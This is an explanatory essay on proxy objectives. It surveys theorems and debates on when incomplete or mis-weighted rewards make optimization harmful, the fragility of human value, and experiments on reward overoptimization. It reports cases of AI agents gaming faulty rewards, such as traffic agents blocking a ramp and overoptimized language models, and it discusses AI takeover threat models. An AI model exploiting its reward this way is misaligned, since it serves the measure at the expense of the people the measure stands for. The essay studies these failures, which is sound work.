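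Neth's happiness and beauty example meets the condition. Neither attribute can exceed 4.32, so in any state with a total of at least u, neither can be below u − 4.32, and the set of such states is bounded. By the same calculation, a floor below −14.32 on the omitted attribute is enough to guarantee, for example, a utility below −10.

The other half of the theorem is that if compactness fails, at least one incomplete proxy avoids this outcome. Neth gives an example in which a state is feasible if x + y ≤ 5 and true utility is x + 2y. Each unit of x given up allows another unit of y, which is worth twice as much. With both floors at 0, maximizing y alone gives (0, 5) and a utility of 10, the best attainable. If the floor on x drops to −100, maximizing y gives (−100, 105), and utility rises to 110, again the best attainable. But if the proxy is x and the floor on y drops to −100, maximizing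 x gives (105, −100) and a utility of −95. Without compactness, the outcome depends on which attribute the designer left out.

*Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, named compactness as the key criterion when discussing Theorem 2. The final version names two criteria, adding that at least one omitted attribute must have a sufficiently low floor. The mathematics always included this condition, but the earlier wording could suggest that compactness alone makes an incomplete objective disastrous.

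### Why trades get worse

To show which utilities and constraints satisfy compactness, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on attribute i. It falls as the attribute increases if each further improvement adds less utility, requires more of the resource, or both.

Proposition 1 lists three conditions that together guarantee compactness. First, the sensitivity of each attribute never increases as the attribute rises, and eventually approaches zero. Second, U and C are each a sum of terms, one per attribute. Third, an extra unit of any attribute raises C by at least a fixed amount.

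For an example that meets all three, suppose two attributes can sum to at most 10, and an attribute at level s is worth 1 − 2⁻ˢ. This value approaches 1 as s rises, and falls more and more steeply as s drops. The best state is (5, 5), worth 1.94. If the second attribute can fall no lower than 0, maximizing the first gives (10, 0), worth 1.00, about half as much. If the second can fall to −10, the system ends at (20, −10), worth −1,022. Compared with (10, 0), the first attribute has gained ten units that are worth almost nothing, while each unit taken from the second has lowered its value by twice as much as the one before.

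The loss can therefore grow much faster than the floor drops. In the happiness and beauty example, every unit of y is worth the same, so the loss grows in step with the drop in the floor. The example also shows that the three conditions are not necessary for compactness. It fails the third, because an extra unit of y takes fewer and fewer resources as y falls, yet its set of acceptable states is bounded.

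The NeurIPS reviewer suggested that the results are simpler than they look. In the reviewer's paraphrase of Theorem 2, moving arbitrarily far can avoid arbitrarily bad outcomes only if there is a way to move arbitrarily far without utility falling arbitrarily low. Although the paraphrase sounds almost circular, the theorem does show that a person would need to check, in a real case, how each omitted attribute trades against the rest and how far it can fall.

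### Two objections

Neth's first objection is that Theorem 2 shows only what would happen if the floors were low enough, not that they are. The person who starts at (2, 2) with floors of 0 still gains from an incomplete proxy because "the lower bound rescues us," as Neth puts it, even though the person's utility and constraint satisfy compactness.

The second objection is that compactness excludes every utility function that is bounded below. If utility never falls below some level m, then every feasible state has a utility of at least m, so the set in the theorem contains all feasible states. Because the theorem leaves out the floors on attributes, any attribute can fall without limit within this set, so the set is not compact.

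Proxies can clearly do harm even when there is a worst possible outcome. Neth replaces x + y with the sigmoid function

1 / (1 + e^−(x + y))

which squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. It ranks all states as before, and the system that maximizes x still makes the same choices. With a floor of 0 on y, the person who started at (3, 3) goes from 0.998 to 0.986, which is worse but still very good. With a floor of −100, the same person ends up almost exactly at 0. That is catastrophic, even though compactness fails and the loss cannot exceed 1.

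Together, these objections show that compactness is neither sufficient nor necessary for actual harm. Many value models in decision analysis use scores from 0 to 1, so they are bounded below too, unless the analyst extends a scale to allow for worse options, as with the apartment above the nightclub. Neth also notes that unbounded utilities cause their own problems for decisions under uncertainty.

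### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two other conditions, both of which rely on Theorem 1. By that theorem, every omitted attribute ends at its floor, so the only remaining question is how good such states can be.

Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. When it holds, a system that maximizes the proxy cannot reach any of these states. Neth supports the condition by comparing the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed supply of resources, where a good settlement would not leave everyone who was absent from the negotiations with nothing.

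Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute starts above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Optimizing the proxy must then eventually leave the person worse off than doing nothing. Neth's example is a university department that uses its number of publications as a proxy for success in research. The department might gain by publishing more papers that are each a little less significant. But if no number of completely insignificant papers could make up for the loss of significance, maximizing publications will eventually do harm.

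In the happiness and beauty example, with floors of 0, Minimal Balance holds because y is 3.32 in the best state. No feasible state with y at 0 is worth more than 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for the person who starts at 6 but not for the one who starts at 4.

Both conditions also require less of the utility function than compactness does. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best. Actual Balance requires a ranking of states but not a measure of how much better one is than another, so replacing x + y with the sigmoid doesn't affect it.

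Omitting an attribute can be harmless or disastrous depending on its floor. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy leaves out x. With floors of 0, the best state has x at 0 and y at 3.58, and maximizing y leads to the same state. So omitting x loses no utility, even though Minimal Balance fails. If the floor on x drops to −100, the best state has x at −0.26 and a utility of 7.2, but maximizing y pushes x to −100, which gives a utility of about −91.

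Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The recommender system starts at 2, 2, 6 and 7, with a utility of 17. A state with well-being at zero and the other three attributes at 5.8 has a utility of 17.3, which is better than the start. A state with diversity at zero can also be better than the start, so neither omitted attribute satisfies the condition. But optimizing revenue and engagement lowers utility to 14.1, because both omitted attributes fall to zero together. A weaker condition would cover this case: every state with all the omitted attributes at their floors is worse than the start. By Theorem 1, this condition is enough to guarantee harm.

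Actual Balance is the condition that states with the attribute at its floor are worse than the present, so it comes close to assuming the conclusion. But people can judge it without writing down a utility function. A department head, for example, can ask whether any number of papers would be acceptable if none of them mattered. No one can ask that question about an attribute they have not thought of, however. In such cases, Neth's argument that the present is reasonably well balanced can only make harm plausible.

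### Two measures of proxy loss

Neth distinguishes two ways to measure the harm. Ideal proxy loss is the highest attainable true utility minus the true utility of the state that maximizes the proxy. It is the same idea as value loss on a fixed list. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the state that maximizes the proxy, and it is negative if the person has gained. These are the results for happiness and beauty:

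| Start | Floor on y | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 2.40 | −0.25 |
| (3, 3) | −100 | 102.32 | 101.68 |
| (2, 2) | −100 | 102.32 | 99.68 |

The outcome degrades gracefully only in the second row. In the first row, the person is worse off, although the final utility of 4.25 is far above the worst attainable utility of 0. In the last two rows, the final utility is close to the worst attainable utility of −100.

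Ideal proxy loss is also the most utility worth giving up to find and maximize the true utility instead of the proxy. In this example, measuring beauty properly would be worth up to 2.40 with a floor of 0. With a floor of −100, it would be worth up to 102.32, although the person cares about beauty as much as before.

### Models in which the damage is bounded

The economists Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply this to AI systems. In their model, a system divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, but its evaluators measure only some of them. Wang and Huang prove that each unmeasured dimension gets no more effort than it would in the ideal allocation, and that total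 value is below the maximum.

This model's outcomes are less severe for two reasons. Effort cannot be negative, and zero effort produces zero quality, so no quality can fall below zero. The system also still gives some weight to the unmeasured qualities. Wang and Huang represent this with a number λ between 0 and 1, the degree to which the evaluation rather than the designer's true objective drives the system's behaviour.

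The recommender example fits this model if each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it and the budget is 100. Suppose evaluators measure two of the four qualities, λ is 0.5, and all the true weights and reward weights are 1. The system then treats the measured qualities as worth 1 each and the unmeasured ones as worth 0.5, so it spends 40 units of effort on each measured quality and 10 on each unmeasured one. Total value is 19.0, compared with 20 for the ideal allocation and 14.1 for a system that ignores the unmeasured qualities. Even a small weight on an omitted attribute can prevent much of the loss, because the first few units of effort add the most value.

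Wang and Huang also argue that evaluators will miss more as AI systems gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need separate checks. If every pair interacts, ten tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and a hundred tools create at least 5,050. Evaluators who could check five dimensions per tool would cover at most 91% of the dimensions with ten tools and 10% with a hundred. They conclude that the distortion grows without bound. But in their model no quality can fall below zero, so total value cannot either, no matter how many dimensions the evaluators miss.

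Catastrophe is possible even when total value has a lower bound. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider it unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid. They develop a different model, in which the true value of an outcome always lies between −1 and 1. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best a system could expect to do if it knew nothing about the world or the designer's preferences. Such a system would be useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. The lower baseline comes from a highly capable system pursuing an objective unrelated to what the designer wants.

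Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true objective. They also prove that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. Similarly, the recommender system's users would have been best off if the optimization had stopped partway. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also discuss remedies, such as holding the omitted attributes constant or updating the proxy over time.

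### How this differs from choosing off a list

Suppose a person who cares about happiness (x) and beauty (y) must choose from four existing states: (3, 3), (2, 2), (3.5, 2.5) and (4, 1). Someone who looks only at x picks (4, 1), which is worth 5, and loses 1 because two of the other states are worth 6. Lowering the floor on y to −100 doesn't change the loss, because none of the four states has y anywhere near that level.

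The limit on the loss for a fixed list also applies when a system can reach any feasible state. In this example, the limit equals the gap in y. On the list, the gap between (3, 3) and (4, 1) is 2, and the gain in x offsets half of it. In the full feasible set, where y has a floor of −100, the gap is 103.32 and the gain in x offsets only 1.00, so the loss is 102.32, close to the limit.

The options on a list were not necessarily chosen for being low in y, but a system that can change the state creates its own options. As long as y is above its floor, there is always another state with slightly less y and slightly more x, so the system keeps trading y for x until y reaches its floor. Neth makes a related contrast with Leonard Savage's decision theory, in which people may be uncertain about the state of the world but cannot change it. The renter is in a similar position, since choosing an apartment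 does not make it noisier.

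## Arguments over whether human value is fragile

When a system pushes omitted attributes down to their floors, the harm depends on how much the remaining attributes are worth without them. In the recommender example, two of the four attributes still gave 71% of the best attainable value because each one counted separately. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that human value is different because losing certain single attributes would make the future almost worthless, however well it did on everything else.

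### Yudkowsky's argument

The first premise is that people care about many separate things. They want pleasure, but they also want to make real discoveries, choose freely and have friends who actually exist. None of these follows from the others, so a mind could have nearly all human values but lack one.

The second premise is that good things exist only if something that values them acts to create them. A powerful mind has other uses for its time, matter and energy, so it will spend none of them on an attribute that its goals leave out. The third premise is that the mind will not correct the omission later, because it judges any change to its goals by its current goals, which do not include the missing attribute.

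The last premise is that some attributes are so important that losing any one of them ruins the rest. Yudkowsky thinks this is true of more than one attribute, but not of all of them. He concludes that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it are derived reliably and in detail from human values.

His main example is a mind that has almost every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. A simple model shows why. Suppose the mind has time for a million experiences, the quality of each new one is a random number from 0 to 1, and any experience is just as good when repeated. If the mind tries n experiences and then repeats the best, its average total quality is highest when n is about 1,400. It then spends more than 99.8% of its time repeating one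 experience. With more time, it would spend an even smaller share exploring.

Two other examples follow the same pattern. A mind might value the feeling of discovery or love but not care whether anything real lies behind it, and so live in what philosophers call an experience machine. Or it might make real discoveries without being conscious, so nobody would enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether the second case is possible.

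Yudkowsky argues that most capable minds would not share human boredom, even though evolution presumably produced it because exploring is useful. In his view, evolution turned a useful strategy into a desire for novelty for its own sake, while most minds would explore only as far as it served their goals. This argument is weaker if the mind has rivals, because they would keep changing its environment and give it new reasons to explore. Even then, it would have no reason to seek novelty that brought no advantage, such as new music.

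In a related essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities he would put at the top of a short list. He suggests that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value, but that people might even want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only these three. A short list might then secure something worthwhile, but each item is hard to specify. A specification of boredom, for example, would have to account for why people tire of hearing the same story but not of breathing.

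### Essential attributes

An attribute is essential if an option with the lowest possible score on it is worth almost nothing, whatever its other scores. An additive model with scores from 0 to 1 can have at most one such attribute. An option that scores 0 on one attribute and 1 on all the others is worth 1 minus that attribute's weight. If the attribute is essential, its weight must therefore be close to 1, which leaves almost no weight for a second essential attribute. Yudkowsky's claim that there are several is incompatible with this kind of model. An additive model could make several omissions ruinous if its scales extended far below zero, as with the apartment above the nightclub. But that does not match Yudkowsky's description of the future without novelty, which he calls dull and pointless, not painful.

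Multiplying the attributes instead of adding them makes all of them essential. In the recommender example, where the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100, both the sum and the product are highest when each attribute is 5. Leaving one attribute out lowers the sum from 20 to 17.3, a loss of 13%, but lowers the product from 625 to 0. Taking logarithms turns the product back into a sum, but each term can then fall without limit, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

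Decision analysts also use models that fall between these two. Keeney and Raiffa's multiplicative utility function is

1 + KU = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

Here uᵢ is the utility of attribute i on a scale from 0 to 1, and kᵢ is the total utility of an option that is best on attribute i and worst on all the others. The constant K is set so that an option that is best on every attribute has a utility of 1. The model applies if people's preferences between gambles on some of the attributes do not depend on the levels of the rest. If the kᵢ sum to 1, the model becomes additive. If they sum to less than 1, the attributes complement each other, so each is worth more when the others are high. If they sum to more than 1, the attributes partly substitute for each other.

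With four equally important attributes, the formula gives the following values for an option that is best on three attributes and worst on the fourth:

| Value of one attribute without the other three | Value of three attributes without the fourth |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 (additive) | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0 (pure product) | 0 |

In this model, omitting an attribute eliminates all value only if each attribute is worthless on its own. If a world with only one of the four attributes has even a hundredth of the best world's value, a world with three of them has almost a quarter of it.

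People also disagree about which attributes are essential. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a fair number of people, including some of his friends, would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss or life in an experience machine. These people would consider the futures in Yudkowsky's first two examples good.

### Grace's reply

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that small errors in an AI system's values would be so harmful. She notes that the standard examples leave out a value entirely, as someone writing a description of a face might forget to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on photographs also learns faces imperfectly, but the faces it produces usually look right. Grace guesses that learned values would have these milder errors, and would preserve much more of what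 people care about than a written list with an item missing.

The recommender system shows how a small error differs from an omission. Suppose it maximizes a weighted sum in which three attributes have the correct weight of 1 and community well-being has a lower weight.

| Weight on well-being | Level of well-being | Loss if value is a sum | Loss if value is a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
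| 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 3% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 11% | 82% |
| 0 | 0 | 13% | 100% |

A weight on well-being that is 10% too low does almost no damage, even if well-being is essential. This supports Grace, but the result depends on the shape of the feasible set. Suppose instead that the four attributes themselves, not their squares, have a fixed total of 20. A system that gives well-being a weight of 0.9 now gains by moving every unit of it to another attribute, so well-being falls to zero. This destroys all value if value is a product, but does no harm if value is a sum, because every way of dividing the 20 units is then equally good.

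Fragility measures how much worse the outcome gets for a given error in the objective. People who agree completely about human values could still give opposite answers about whether value is fragile, because they may have different errors in mind or different assumptions about which outcomes the system can reach and how hard it searches. For example, one person may imagine an all-powerful system with a mistake in its goals, while another imagines many limited systems that people keep adjusting.

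Grace also says the traditional argument assumes that an AI system quickly takes over the world and keeps its original values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can modify or replace them, and the outcome depends on whether people correct the errors faster than the systems' influence grows. Even if some error became permanent, the future might still be one that people today would recognize as wonderful, though not the best possible.

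One weakness of the comparison with faces is that face generators produce typical faces rather than searching for the image that scores highest as a face. When researchers search, without other constraints, for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they tend to get noise and meaningless fine patterns. Learned values may therefore be good enough for a system that imitates ordinary good behaviour but not for one that searches for whatever scores highest on those values.

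Grace returned to the subject in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which describes several gaps she sees in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's survival. One is that human value may not be fragile. The argument starts from the claim that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, partly because goal-directed behaviour is economically useful. A system that pursues its goals less single-mindedly would be less likely to search for extreme outcomes, so the same error in its values might do less harm.

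### Why the extremes might be different

Yudkowsky has also claimed that small errors are dangerous even if nothing is missing. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's remark that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value it created would fall off rapidly. The closest thing to a formal argument for this that Carlsmith has seen is extremal Goodhart, a version of Goodhart's law. Goodhart's law says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

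The argument begins with two utility functions, the true one and a slightly wrong one, that give mostly similar scores to familiar situations. Extreme optimization searches a far larger space, where the scores may no longer be similar. If they aren't, a state with the highest possible score on the wrong function is, on average, no better on the true one than a random arrangement of matter and energy, which is worth very little to anyone.

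Carlsmith does not think this argument is airtight, and says it needs a much better account of when and why the agreement breaks down. The argument works only if the relationship between the scores changes at the extremes, as when the cheapest large apartments near the office turn out to be above nightclubs. A positive correlation below 1 is not enough, because with normally distributed scores a longer search still raises the true score on average.

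The argument would also apply to differences between people. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups agree about most everyday cases, but the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. If every small difference in values had this effect, almost everyone's ideal future would be worthless to almost everyone else. Carlsmith thinks many people would create a far better future than that. He suggests that to the extent differences between people do less damage than the argument implies, some differences between people and AI systems may too.

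### A complete list with the wrong tradeoffs

Even a system that values everything people value can trade those things off at the wrong rates. Cross and colleagues prove how bad the outcome can then be if the feasible set is bounded. Their result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls.

A tradeoff proxy increases with every attribute, so a system that optimizes it hard enough reaches the frontier. But for every point on the frontier, some tradeoff proxy has its highest value only there. Optimizing a tradeoff proxy hard enough can therefore lead to the point on the frontier that is worst by the true values, but never to anything worse.

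In the recommender example, if value is a sum and each attribute has a floor of 0, the worst points on the frontier have one attribute at 10 and the rest at 0, for a total of 10, half the value of the best state. A designer who includes all four attributes but gives three of them a hundredth of their correct weight gets an outcome worth 10.3, hardly better than the 10 from leaving those three out. Cross and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It might buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

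The renter's four apartments are all on the Pareto frontier, including D, which has the lowest true value. Weights of 0.01 for rent, 0.65 for commuting, 0.01 for floor area and 0.33 for quiet include every attribute but rank D first, and D's true value is 0.39 lower than B's. The renter never lost more than 0.15 by leaving out a single attribute.

Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if enough optimization always brings true value down to the lowest level in the feasible set. By this definition, the renter's wrong weights are catastrophic, even though D is only a small, expensive apartment. The absolute harm depends on how bad the worst feasible state is.

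A tradeoff proxy can be fully catastrophic only if some state on the frontier dominates no other state. D meets this condition because every other apartment beats it on something. Cross and colleagues consider the condition possible but not very natural for a continuous set of states. A system can usually make a state worse without gaining anything, for example by wasting resources, and the original state then dominates the new one. At the other extreme, tradeoff errors do no harm in some feasible sets, such as one where a single state is best on every attribute. Cross and colleagues regard such sets as equally unnatural.

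### Small disagreements and thin spikes

Another of their theorems allows errors of any kind, including errors unrelated to tradeoffs. It assumes a continuous, bounded world, like a fixed number of atoms in a box, where each state has a value between 0 and 1. Developers accept an AI system if, for a state drawn at random, the chance that the system's value differs from the true value by more than a tolerance α is less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that for any α and β above zero, however small, some proxy passes this test and is still catastrophic.

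To construct one, they add a thin spike to the true value function at the worst state, so that the proxy gives this state the highest value. A few other small changes ensure that no other state ties with it. Making the spike thin enough keeps the disagreement within β. If each of the developers' random tests has a one in a billion chance of landing on the spike, a million tests have only about a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

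An optimizer, by contrast, searches for such states. Cross and colleagues describe one kind that multiplies each state's probability by e^(kg), where g is the state's proxy value and k is the optimizing power, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the states on the spike have a total starting probability of one in a billion, a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 0, while all other states have a proxy value and a true value of 0.9.

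| Optimizing power k | Probability of a state on the spike | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.002% | 0.90 |
| 207 | 50% | 0.45 |
| 300 | 99.99% | 0.00 |

People who watched the system at low power would see no sign of the problem. This is one reason Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, instead of relying only on training before deployment.

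The conclusion would be different if developers could limit the error in every state. Suppose the proxy g is never more than α away from the true value f. Let x be the state that g ranks highest and y the state that is truly best. Then

f(x) ≥ g(x) − α ≥ g(y) − α ≥ f(y) − 2α

If the value model's error is at most α everywhere, the loss is at most 2α, no matter how hard the system optimizes. Value is therefore robust to errors that are small everywhere. It is still fragile to large errors, even rare ones, and random testing can't rule these out because it can only show that they are rare.

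### What people count as perfect

In a world with a finite number of states, high accuracy can rule out a catastrophic proxy, but the accuracy required may be extreme. Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI system that controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. A proxy could match human values on the other three settings and still give the crash the highest value, so even one error in four is too many. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, and an error about one of them could be catastrophic.

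The requirement is less strict if people consider several states perfect. Suppose people consider 100 of 1,000 states perfect and give the others at least two different values. A catastrophic proxy must then be wrong about all 100 perfect states and at least one other, an error rate of at least 10.1%. If many different futures would be excellent, as Grace's reply suggests, human value may be less fragile than if only one were good enough.

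This is only a partial guarantee, because a proxy counts as catastrophic only if every possible optimizer ends up in the worst state. A proxy that gives one terrible state the same top score as the perfect ones doesn't count, because some optimizers would choose a perfect state, even though others would choose the terrible one.

### How likely a catastrophic proxy is

These theorems all show that catastrophic or partly catastrophic proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that the theorems do not establish how likely training is to produce one. They describe the proxy with the spike as not particularly natural, and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

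To calculate the probability, researchers would need to know how likely training is to produce each proxy. Machine-learning systems seem to favour simple functions, so researchers could assume that simpler proxies are more likely. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions, and the choice of language can make the probability of any given proxy arbitrarily high or low. Researchers would have to work out which notion of simplicity matches a real training method.

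Wrong tradeoffs between attributes are a more ordinary error than a hidden spike in the value function. In experiments, people adjust the weights they give attributes too little for the range of the options, and they change those weights when an analyst splits an objective into parts. A system that learns from their judgments could make the same mistakes even if its value function has no odd features. The damage would depend on the shape of the frontier, so even developers who have included every attribute need to know how much of one attribute the system can gain by giving up a little of another.

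## Training experiments with incomplete rewards

An AI system may be able to gain a little of one attribute by giving up a lot of another, but only experiments can show whether ordinary training leads it to make that trade. To test this, researchers train a system on a faulty reward, then score its behaviour on something closer to what they wanted. The reward may omit an attribute or give it the wrong weight. It may also cover every attribute but contain errors because a network estimated it from limited data.

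Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned high rewards.

### Nine faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulators: road traffic, an epidemic, a patient with type 1 diabetes, and an Atari game about a plane flying over a river. They trained agents on each reward, varying the agents' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and then scored the agents on a true reward they had also specified.

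| Simulator | Fault in the reward | Kind of fault | True reward fell | Abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalized too little | Wrong weight | No | |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalized too little | Wrong weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of travel time | Substitute | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near a junction | Partial measurement | Yes | Yes |
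| Epidemic | Illness penalized too little | Wrong weight | No | |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Missing attribute | Yes | Yes |
| Atari | Smooth movement given too little weight | Wrong weight | No | |
| Atari | Penalty for shooting added | Substitute | No | |
| Diabetes | Cost of insulin left out | Missing attribute | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in both cases with a missing attribute, but in only one of the four with a wrong weight. The researchers picked the nine cases themselves, so these counts cannot establish a general rate. In one of the other three wrong-weight cases, the Atari reward gave smooth movement too little weight. Larger agents did no worse there, but longer training reduced the true reward after an initial improvement.

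In the epidemic simulator, the agent raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing each day. The true reward counts infections, the burden of the restrictions and their political cost, but the faulty reward omits the political cost. The larger agent imposed strict rules earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public would see strict rules without visible signs of an epidemic. Some people might prefer that policy, so the measured loss depends on the weight the researchers gave to political cost.

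The diabetes agent learned to lower the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, although the true reward was the patient's total expected cost. Larger agents reduced the risk further but used more insulin. At the prices in the study, an emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger agents used so much extra insulin that their treatment cost more overall.

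The abrupt losses came from agents that switched to a different strategy. In one traffic simulation, the agent controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. Smaller agents learned to merge smoothly, but larger ones stopped on the ramp and never merged, which would have been hard to predict by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Suppose 20 cars travel at 22 metres per second if one of them merges. If that car stays on the ramp, the other 19 can travel at 25, and the average speed of all 20 rises to 23.75, even though one driver never arrives. A car either merges or stops, whereas an insulin dose can rise a little at a time, which may be why the loss was gradual in the diabetes simulator.

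Checking the correlation between the faulty and true rewards would not have given much warning either. Over 30 runs of each agent, the correlation was strongly positive in most of the simulations, including some in which the true reward fell. It was somewhat lower for fully trained agents than for agents early in training. It was negative only when the faulty reward used average speed in place of travel time.

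### A learned reward that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied estimation error in the reward and did not remove anything from it on purpose. They replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

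They applied pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far the answers had moved from the original model's, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when every answer is as likely as before and grows as the probabilities shift. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

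Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α mainly determines how fast the gold score improves at first, and β determines how strongly the improvement fades and reverses. Both depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher.

To see how gradual the decline is, take α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are invented values, in the best-of-n formula.

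| Answers generated | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers instead of 1,000 loses only 7% of the gain, and losing all of it would take more answers than anyone could practically generate. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully with 60,000.

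Reinforcement learning can go further. Its curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that value. Without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the curve holds that far, training for about 2.7 times as long as it takes to reach the peak erases all the gains, and training longer leaves the model worse than at the start.

The decline was smooth, and a larger language model did not make it worse. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This result may differ from the traffic experiment because the larger traffic agents had found a new strategy. A comparison of only two language model sizes could easily have missed a similar sudden change in strategy.

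The same kind of curve appears when developers train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits the results of these methods well when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. A quadratic in d fits about as well, so the data are consistent with either formula.

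### Noise, missing features and rare extremes

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If the noise had as much variance as the gold score, for example, the gold score would still rise, but half as fast as the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. A proxy might learn that longer answers are better, because that was true in its training data, and then reward answers that are far too long. They note that this resembles the missing attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems, since the proxy fails to respond to a feature that matters.

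But the gold model is itself a reward model. If it leaves out a quality that people care about, the proxy will probably leave it out too, and the experiment cannot detect the loss.

More comparisons help with estimation errors, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain is roughly proportional to

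√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. If K is large enough not to matter, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases the gain by only about a quarter. Moving further from the original model than log M brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization. The law assumes that the comparisons reflect everything in the true reward. A renter who compares apartments from photographs alone will never teach a reward model about noise, however many pairs they judge.

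Developers often penalize KL divergence during training to keep a model close to its original behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose a model gives an answer with a mistaken reward of one million once in a trillion times, and training raises this to once in 100,000. The average reward rises by 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015, less than a thousandth of the divergence from picking the better of two answers. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, although almost every answer stays the same and the model is about as useful as before. The proof shows that such models exist, but training may not find them.

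They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty can make true value arbitrarily high. Two open reward models seemed mostly light-tailed when tested on tens of thousands of texts. A direct search for texts with extreme rewards also found little to exploit. A model that produced the highest-reward text from this search 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a higher KL divergence than picking the best of 60,000 answers.

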